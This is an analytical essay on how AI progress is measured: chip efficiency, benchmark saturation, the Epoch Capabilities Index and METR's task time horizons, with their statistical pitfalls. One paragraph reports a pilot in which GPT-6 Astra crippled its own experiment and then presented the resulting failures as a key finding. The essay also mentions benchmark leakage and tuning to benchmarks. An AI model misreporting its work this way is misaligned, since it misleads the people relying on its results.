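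The gain is as real for those developers as one from smaller transistors, but it may be a loss for a scientist who needs 64-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia made its B300 chip over 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit calculations partly by removing many of the 64-bit circuits.

The larger problem with extending the line is that the two main sources of growth are running out. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice before each number has a single bit. Instruction overhead is down to about 11% of the energy, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.12. Together these sources supplied 77% of the doublings up to 2023. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports that Dally still expects Huang's law to continue through new number systems, more sparsity and better memory circuits. He may be right, but those gains would have to come from different sources.

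### Performance per watt and per dollar

Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, doubling every two years. Manufacturing accounts for a small part of this, since Dally's threefold gain over twelve years comes to about 10% a year. According to Intel's brief, 18A delivers 18% more performance than Intel 3 at the same power, or 38% lower power at the same performance, but a designer can't get both in full.

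Manufacturers' efficiency figures don't always agree. TSMC announced a 30% improvement for its 2-nanometre node over the previous one, but Jones measured the bars on a chart that the company showed with its paper on the node and found a 55% improvement. The chart was not in the final paper.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. To account for different number formats, it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. An H100's score is the same at 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second as at 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, so halving the bits raises the score only if speed more than doubles.

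Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Extending the 6% rate for a decade gives a 1.8-fold gain, while extending the average rate for the whole period gives a 54-fold gain.

The mix of chips also affects the slope. Epoch AI weights chips by spending, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. If more spending moved to Google's chips, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip got faster or cheaper.

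All these speeds are theoretical peaks, which a chip reaches only if data arrive fast enough. Constantin reports that over 20 years peak computing speed rose 90,000-fold while the bandwidth of main memory rose 30-fold. Stacked memory beside the processor has eased the problem, at a much higher price per gigabyte. But the B300, though faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic, has the same memory bandwidth, so a program that spends most of its time waiting for data would run hardly any faster on it.

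## 2018 to 2026: Benchmark scores and the indexes that join them

Faster chips let developers train larger AI models, but chip speed doesn't measure what those models can do. Researchers mostly use benchmarks for that, and each benchmark gives only a short trend line. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. GLUE, a set of nine English-language tests from 2018, lasted about a year before its creators published a harder successor.

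### Why one benchmark gives a short line

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, stayed useful for longer. In 2020 the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

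From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. Extending that trend from 2023 would have put the score above 100% in 2024. The actual gain over the next two years was under 4 points, but this is poor evidence that the models were improving more slowly, because the exam left almost no room for higher scores.

In early 2025, MMLU's lead author and others published a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model initially scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 the best score was 44.7%. A chart of the top score on the leading knowledge exam would have dropped from about 90% to 13% in a year when models were improving.

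Faulty questions also matter more as scores rise. Suppose the grader rejects correct answers to 5% of a benchmark's problems. Those faults account for at most a fourteenth of a model's failures when it solves 30% of the problems, but half when it solves 90%. Leaked questions instead raise scores, since a model that saw the answers in training can repeat them.

Developers can also tune a model to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, benchmarks understate how far those models lag behind closed ones.

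### Three meanings of "coding ability"

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023, contains 2,294 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and it succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. The best model at the time solved about 2% of the problems.

Some problem descriptions were too vague, and some tests rejected valid fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers screen the problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o scored 33% on this subset, against 16% on the full set. An analyst who joined the two series without adjustment would have recorded a doubling of ability, even though the model was the same.

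OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The 2024 screening had aimed to remove unfair tests, but those that remained mattered more once models could solve most of the other problems.

In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This standard is stricter than passing tests, because a maintainer can reject code that passes them all, for instance if nobody else could understand it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in a comparison that Anthropic published in November.

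| Benchmark | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | The change passes the project's tests | About 2%, best model of 2023 |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | The same, on 500 screened problems | 33%, GPT-4o |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (2026) | A maintainer would merge the change | 49%, Claude Fable 5.2 |

Each row measures a different task, so the last column is not a trend, although it looks like one. The third measure is the best suited to forecasting how much usable code AI will write, but it has only a few weeks of data so far.

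### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to build one long line out of many short ones. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 benchmarks, and it now uses 41. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which is how steeply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

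Epoch AI illustrates discrimination with WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (discrimination 0.08) | ARC-AGI (discrimination 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

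A benchmark with high discrimination separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range of ability.

A statistical fit finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best explain all the scores, without using release dates or training compute. It includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

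An invented example shows how the index compares two models that have no benchmark in common. If every benchmark has a discrimination of 0.1, rearranging the formula gives

ability − difficulty = 10 × ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 73% then puts a model 10 points above the benchmark, 88% puts it 20 points above, and 27% puts it 10 points below.

| Model | Score on benchmark P | Score on benchmark Q |
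|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

If the old model's ability is set at 100, benchmark P's difficulty is 10 points higher, at 110, and the middle model's ability is 20 points above that, at 130. Benchmark Q's difficulty is 10 points above the middle model, at 140, and the new model is 10 points above Q, at 150. The new model is therefore 50 points ahead of the old one. Neither benchmark could have measured this gap well alone, because the formula predicts that the new model would score 98% on P and the old one 2% on Q.

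As with any splice, the result depends on the overlap set. If Q's discrimination is really 0.15, the same scores put the new model at 143, and its lead over the middle one shrinks from 20 points to 13. Two models tested on Q are too few to detect the error. The real fit uses about 200 models, but most have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

### Current values and the yearly slope

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. The best score among other models rose by 6 points a year. The record was 126 in March 2023, held by GPT-4, and 162 (90% interval 159 to 166) in June 2026, held by Claude Fable 5.

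Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it. Extending the trend from Claude Fable 5 gives 168 for that month, so the new record was about five months ahead of the trend.

Part of this lead may come from revisions to the scale. The newsletter gave the previous record as GPT-6 Astra's 169, but Jaeho Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put it at 166. New test results for GPT-6 Astra could explain the change. But because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's score can also change when it adds results for other models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has appeared at both 154.0 and 153.1. A forecaster should take every point from a single edition of the index.

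### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Epoch AI defends drawing conclusions from changes in the index's slope. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point jump is equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. The units are arbitrary, so the slope has no meaning on its own, but a change in slope should indicate that progress has sped up or slowed down.

This defence relies on the assumed curve. In the invented example, going from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each count as 10 points. If scores rose with ability in a straight line instead, the first step would be about 1.5 times as large as the second (23 percentage points against 15). Both curves rank the models in the same order, and the data on most benchmarks are too sparse and noisy to show which is right.

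The choice of curve probably makes little difference to the overall results, because a plain ranking of the models has a correlation of about 0.97 with their index values. But concluding from the index that progress doubled requires assuming that a point represents as much ability at 155 as at 125. The fit also assumes that the curve has the same shape for chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks. If the shape could differ between benchmarks, the scores would show only which model is better, not by how much.

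The index also assumes that ability can be reduced to a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, concedes that this is "of course not the case" and defends the assumption mainly for its simplicity. Jaeho Lee's analysis shows that a model's score can vary by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on an index of maths benchmarks alone and 164 on one of software engineering, a difference equal to about five months of progress on the overall trend. Claude Fable 5.1 trailed it overall, 164 to 166, but led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

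### Did new benchmarks tilt the index?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up in April 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around that time, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are particularly good at these subjects, so the new tests could have tilted the index in their favour.

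Suppose that models gain 10 points of general ability a year, and that from 2024 they gain an extra 5 a year on reasoning tasks only. An index with no reasoning benchmarks rises by 10 points a year. If the index later consists entirely of reasoning benchmarks, it rises by 15 points a year, a 1.5-fold acceleration. The reasoning gain is real, but the old benchmarks would not have recorded it, so the acceleration partly reflects a change in what the index measures.

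On average, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. A tilt would produce this pattern, because scores on the new tests would rise faster than general ability, and the excess would appear in the fit partly as higher ability and partly as steeper curves. Sharper discrimination alone doesn't speed up the index, because a given rise in score converts into fewer index points when the curve is steep.

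Steep curves also give the new tests more influence. In Epoch AI's formula, a benchmark's weight near its midpoint grows roughly with the square of its discrimination (steepness), so a benchmark 1.5 times as steep as another counts about 2.25 times as much if their scores are equally noisy. The evidence for a tilt is only suggestive, though, because a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard will also have a steep curve.

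In Epoch AI's table of scores, the best model without reasoning gained 3.8 points in the fifteen months before June 2024 and 7.6 points in the eight months after, a rise from about 3 points a year to 11. Reasoning models can't directly account for a speed-up among models that don't reason. A tilt could explain it, or better training methods that developers applied to both kinds of model. The speed-up could also be noise, since the 90% interval for GPT-4, where the calculation starts, runs from 121 to 130.

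### Epoch AI's cross-checks

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test.

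On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate. The result held when the analysts filled in values between releases to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

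The three measures that agree are not independent. As Epoch AI acknowledges, they all concentrate on programming and maths, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. The slope of the maths index may also be distorted, because its only benchmark from before 2024 discriminates 30 to 40% less sharply between models than the newer ones do. How much evidence the time horizon adds depends on how METR assembled its tasks.

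WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not trained models much for these conditions, which could explain why progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. But the benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not reveal a break in the trend even if there was one.

Progress on tasks with checkable answers very likely sped up in 2024, but it is much less certain that general ability sped up by the same factor. Epoch AI could test whether the choice of benchmarks tilts the index by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. It could test the effect of the assumed curve by refitting the index with a different curve. If the bend still appeared in both tests, it would be much better evidence of a general acceleration.

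### METR's 1.9-fold estimate

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic relied on a similar index to conclude that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. AECI scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

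That interval assumes that METR chose the right method of analysis. Across alternative methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads METR's chart as showing a later trend of about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15. After another year, Anthropic's models would be 17 points higher under the lowest estimate and 44 points higher under the highest.

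Much depends on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026 as the first of a larger class of models. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at that release, with no lasting change of pace, could fit the data from the public models alone. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them, so they may be versions of the same models and add little independent evidence.

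A rough calculation from Epoch AI's public scores shows the same sensitivity. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025. From then until Claude Opus 4.8 came out in late May 2026, it rose by 16 points a year, 1.3 times as fast. Extending the period by twelve days to include Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, raises the rate to 22 points a year and the ratio to 1.7.

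Including models from all developers reduces METR's estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a third, that Anthropic's bend may be the same one-time speedup OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

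The public scores fit this explanation fairly well. OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year between September 2024 and August 2025, and by about 17 a year from then to April 2026. If Anthropic was catching up on a known method, the faster pace is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

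The choice of benchmarks could skew Anthropic's index at least as easily as the public one. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and is only sparsely linked to Epoch AI's public data, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. A company has good reason to write tests for the skills it is currently training. If Anthropic added many such tests around October 2025, the index would bend upwards even if general ability kept improving at the same pace.

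Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were also too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.1, if a model's ability rises from 30 to 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty, its score rises only from 95% to 97%. In the middle of the range, the same 5 points would raise it from 50% to 62%. Small errors in high scores therefore become large errors in estimated ability. These errors could be in either direction, since leaked questions inflate a top model's score and faulty graders stop it from reaching 100%.

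METR also had evidence that doesn't depend on the index, including staff interviews and data on training. This evidence should make the finding more credible than the index alone would, but outsiders can't judge by how much because of Anthropic's redactions.

### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders check each result against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October 2026.

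At 65%, Epoch AI would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output length so tightly that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch AI published another round in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied at the top of the ECI.

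If the work tasks had a discrimination between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the gap from 65% to 82% would correspond to 4 to 11 points on the index. At 14 points a year, that is four to ten months of progress between two models with the same index score. The sample is small and people graded it by hand, so the true gap could be narrower. But OpenAI's new model also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had in October, even though the new model was about 5 points higher on the index.

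The set of work tasks may eventually drift too. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average score on the remaining ones will understate how much of the original work AI can do.

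## 2025 and 2026: The length of tasks that AI can complete

ECI points have no meaning outside the index, so a reader can't work out what a model can do from a score of 174. METR's 50% time horizon instead expresses ability in human working time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That reading assumes that an hour means the same thing at every point on the chart's vertical axis and in every version of the chart, and that it means the same thing in ordinary work.

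### From timed people to a 50% crossing

METR published the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which used 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Who set the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA, single steps of software work | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff, timed |
| HCAST, mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Outside professionals for 76 tasks, researchers' estimates for 21 |
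| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 7 | 8 hours | Fixed at 8 hours |

One of the shortest tasks, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a trading program takes eight hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. RE-Bench tasks are an exception because people worked for about eight hours to get the best score they could. METR counts a model as successful on these tasks if it matches those people's average score.

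Each model attempts each task about eight times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length, which is equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

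For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, h was 59 minutes, and predicted success was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β close to 1, so the formula is approximately h / (h + t). Predicted success is then 20% on a four-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, explains that models usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% for each. When GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

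### Seven months per doubling

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date for models from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was roughly five times shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 213 days.

The researchers trust this slope more than the horizon of any one model. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's measured horizon. That shifts the whole line up without changing its slope.

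The level also depends on whose times are used. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At a doubling every seven months, that difference equals 16 to 29 months of progress. METR's horizons mostly use contractors' times, so they measure a task by how long it takes someone new to the project.

An error that varies with task length changes the slope of the trend line, as Kwa and colleagues found when they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, which uses programmers' estimates of how long each problem takes. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Over a year, doubling every 70 days gives 37-fold growth, while doubling every 104 days gives 11-fold growth.

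The programmers had underestimated how long contractors need to solve the easiest problems. Weak models solve few other problems, so their estimated time horizons were too short, which made the improvement in later models look larger than it was.

### A larger task set steepens the line

In January 2026 METR replaced its first task set, TH1, with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the length of tasks that models can complete for only 14 of its 33 models, because some of the rest were no longer available and others had been far from the frontier when they came out.

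| Model | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 1.11 |

Between TH1 and TH1.1, the measured horizon of one GPT-4 version fell 57%, while GPT-5's rose 55%. No single factor can convert TH1 horizons to TH1.1 horizons, because the ratio of TH1.1 to TH1 is below 1 for the old models and above 1 for the recent ones. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on TH1 and 91-fold on TH1.1, a difference of about three-quarters of a doubling.

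The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. That means about a quarter more doublings per year, 2.8 instead of 2.2, though METR describes the progress as 20% more rapid. The horizon grows sevenfold a year at the new rate and 4.6-fold at the old one.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but three models got nearly the same horizons on the new tasks with either program. For o3, the horizons were 116 and 119 minutes. Most of the change therefore comes from the tasks and from random variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but judged the improved task set to be worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

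The new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval, but METR points out that this interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, while TH1 and TH1.1 have most of their tasks in common. A shift of this size is therefore more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new.

The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, the value TH1 had reached with later models added. METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those models fail almost every task longer than a minute, so the new tasks would probably have changed their horizons very little. The revision left these early points fixed, lowered the middle of the line and slightly raised the end, so the overall slope stayed the same but the bend became sharper. Part of the visible acceleration in AI progress therefore comes from the change in tasks.

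### Dates for a working month

Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. The number of days until the horizon reaches that length is the number of doublings still needed, multiplied by the doubling time:

days = doubling time × log₂(167 hours / current horizon)

On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes (4.8 hours), so 5.12 doublings remained, which would take 844 days at 165 days each. On TH1.1, its horizon was 5.3 hours, so 4.97 doublings remained, which would take 651 days at 131 days each. METR also gives doubling times based only on models released since 2024, which produce two more dates.

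| Task set | Models used for the slope | Doubling time | Days from Opus 4.5 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 844 | March 2028 |
| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 651 | September 2027 |
| TH1 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 558 | June 2027 |
| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 442 | February 2027 |

The change of task set brings the first date forward by 193 days, of which 169 come from the steeper slope and 24 from the higher starting point. Choosing a later starting year has a larger effect, 286 days on TH1 and 209 on TH1.1. Unless a date quoted from the chart is given with its task set and the years the trend is fitted to, the reader can't tell whether a new date reflects new models.

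### Guesses at the top of the scale

METR has timed human completions for only 5 of TH1.1's 31 long tasks and relies on estimates for the other 26. It had timings for 6 of the 14 long tasks in TH1, so the share with estimated lengths rose from 57% to 84%. Across all tasks, the share rose from 12% in TH1 to 29% in TH1.1, the latter figure reported by Nguyen and Fithian. The upper part of the chart therefore increasingly depends on researchers' judgment of how long the work would take.

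Human completion times and estimates of task length are both noisy. According to METR's March 2026 analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

Random errors like these bias the top of the scale upwards. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, just as the highest exam scores are disproportionately lucky ones. METR simulated the effect and found that correcting for it might cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, but would hardly change the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

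A 36% cut removes 0.64 of the about 7.7 doublings between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the doubling time would lengthen by roughly 9%. This agrees well with ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, in which doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

ErnestScribbler also corrected an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if someone gives up after six hours, the attempt doesn't affect the task's recorded length, even though the task would probably take that person longer than that. Including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the newest model had the largest rise and the oldest had the smallest, this would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth over the whole period.

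Neither analysis shows whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would show this. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the latest horizons would be too low by a factor of two relative to the early ones. Correcting this would shorten the doubling time by about 11%, so progress would be faster than the chart shows.

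### The 16-hour limit

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added no more points until it had harder tasks.

According to the formula, if β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve 60% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon should solve 75%. With 31 tasks, the standard error of the average is about nine percentage points, so the test can barely distinguish two models when one has twice the horizon of the other.

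Running each task more often doesn't help much, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of repeated attempts gave unanimous results, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

Near this limit the horizon also depends on the statistical method. Until March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty that discouraged steep curves. This lengthened the horizon for strong models, because a flatter curve that matches their high success on medium-length tasks falls to 50% only at a much greater length. For weak models the penalty tended to shorten the horizon. The mistake therefore made the trend line steeper, and correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at the TH1.1 rate.

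METR then looked at other modeling choices, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the hardest case. The model's horizon was 12 hours on the corrected fit. When METR marked every task under 15 minutes as solved, the estimate dropped to nine hours, even though this credited the model with more successes than it had. The estimate dropped because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%.

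A handful of tasks affected the result more than any of these choices did. The problem statements of about 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving those tasks out cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, where the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate and the model is good at optimising code.

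METR generally answers such criticism by saying that these alternatives mostly stay within its published intervals, which are very wide, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the analysis. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but it gives less support to reading the chart by its points, as most people do.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the TH1.1 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it, and allowed difficulty to vary with human time along a flexible curve.

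Apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the curve is close to a straight line. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, on all twelve measures of accuracy. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

The flat stretch has little influence on the straight-line fit, even though the frontier passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, because the fit uses results from tasks of every length. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' fitted abilities directly, without converting them into minutes, the rescaled abilities were almost identical to the horizons from that fit.

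The published line therefore works better as an index of ability than as a measure of task length. Forecasters can use its slope to estimate how fast ability on these tasks is growing, but they should not take the minutes literally when judging which tasks a model could do in 2024. The paper does not dispute the exponential growth, and it notes that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons.

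METR had partly anticipated the criticism. Its March 2026 analysis found that a fit with the same steepness for every model predicts best, and Nguyen and Fithian started from that version. METR also listed a separate measure of how hard tasks are for AI as an improvement it had yet to make, and called human time a "very imperfect proxy" for that difficulty.

The finding matters more for forecasts than for past results, because the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it flattens again, a slightly better model could gain weeks of measured horizon, whereas if it steepens, the horizon would hardly grow even as models kept improving.

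### Did the short tasks create the 2024 acceleration?

The flat stretch begins close to where METR joined two kinds of task. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin.

SWAA and HCAST tasks differ in what they require as well as in length. An SWAA task is a single step, such as choosing a file. People are timed until they answer, and models get a simple prompt. An HCAST task, even one that takes a person two minutes, requires the model to use tools on a computer and respond to what happens. A model that can't do this will fail both two-minute and 20-minute HCAST tasks.

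This could produce a false acceleration. Suppose general skill grows steadily, but models learn to use tools within a single year. Their horizons stay near the join until then. Afterwards, the models pass a whole range of tasks at once, and the line bends upwards. Anyone who extends the steep part assumes that a one-time gain will recur.

METR's earliest results suggest that the join was not the main cause. Before the short SWAA tasks existed, METR measured models from 2023 and 2024 on the other two sets. Time horizons for the 2024 models were already doubling about every three months, so the short tasks can't have produced that pace. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet included, horizons measured without short tasks doubled every 191 days from 2023 onward, close to the 212 days for all tasks since 2019. In March 2026, METR reported that leaving out the short tasks changed horizons by less than 10%.

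But these checks don't cover the earlier years against which growth in 2024 looks fast. GPT-2 and GPT-3 solved none of the longer tasks, so their horizons depend entirely on the short ones, and METR simply assigned GPT-2 zeros on the rest. If the short tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest, the early horizons are too long, which could make early growth look too slow. The difference in growth between the two periods is therefore uncertain.

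Dropping the short tasks doesn't remove the possible hurdle of tool use either, since that lies within HCAST. A better test is whether the fast pace continued once models' horizons were well past 30 minutes. From o3 in April 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew from two hours to twelve, doubling every 115 days. That suggests a lasting change, but using the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 212 days, the same as the original trend.

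The ECI offers independent evidence of the speedup. It doesn't use human times, so errors in how METR timed short and long tasks can't affect it, and Epoch AI found that its growth also sped up in 2024. If both accelerations were artefacts, METR's method of combining tasks and the ECI's method of combining benchmarks would both have to have failed in the same year. This isn't far-fetched, because the benchmarks added to the ECI around then may have made its trend steeper.

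The agreement therefore makes a timing error an unlikely explanation, but it says little about abilities that neither series tests.

### The November 2026 update

METR resumed the chart on 20 November 2026 with a new set of tasks, TH2. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets, and others are more open-ended. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results as evidence on how far AI could speed up AI research.

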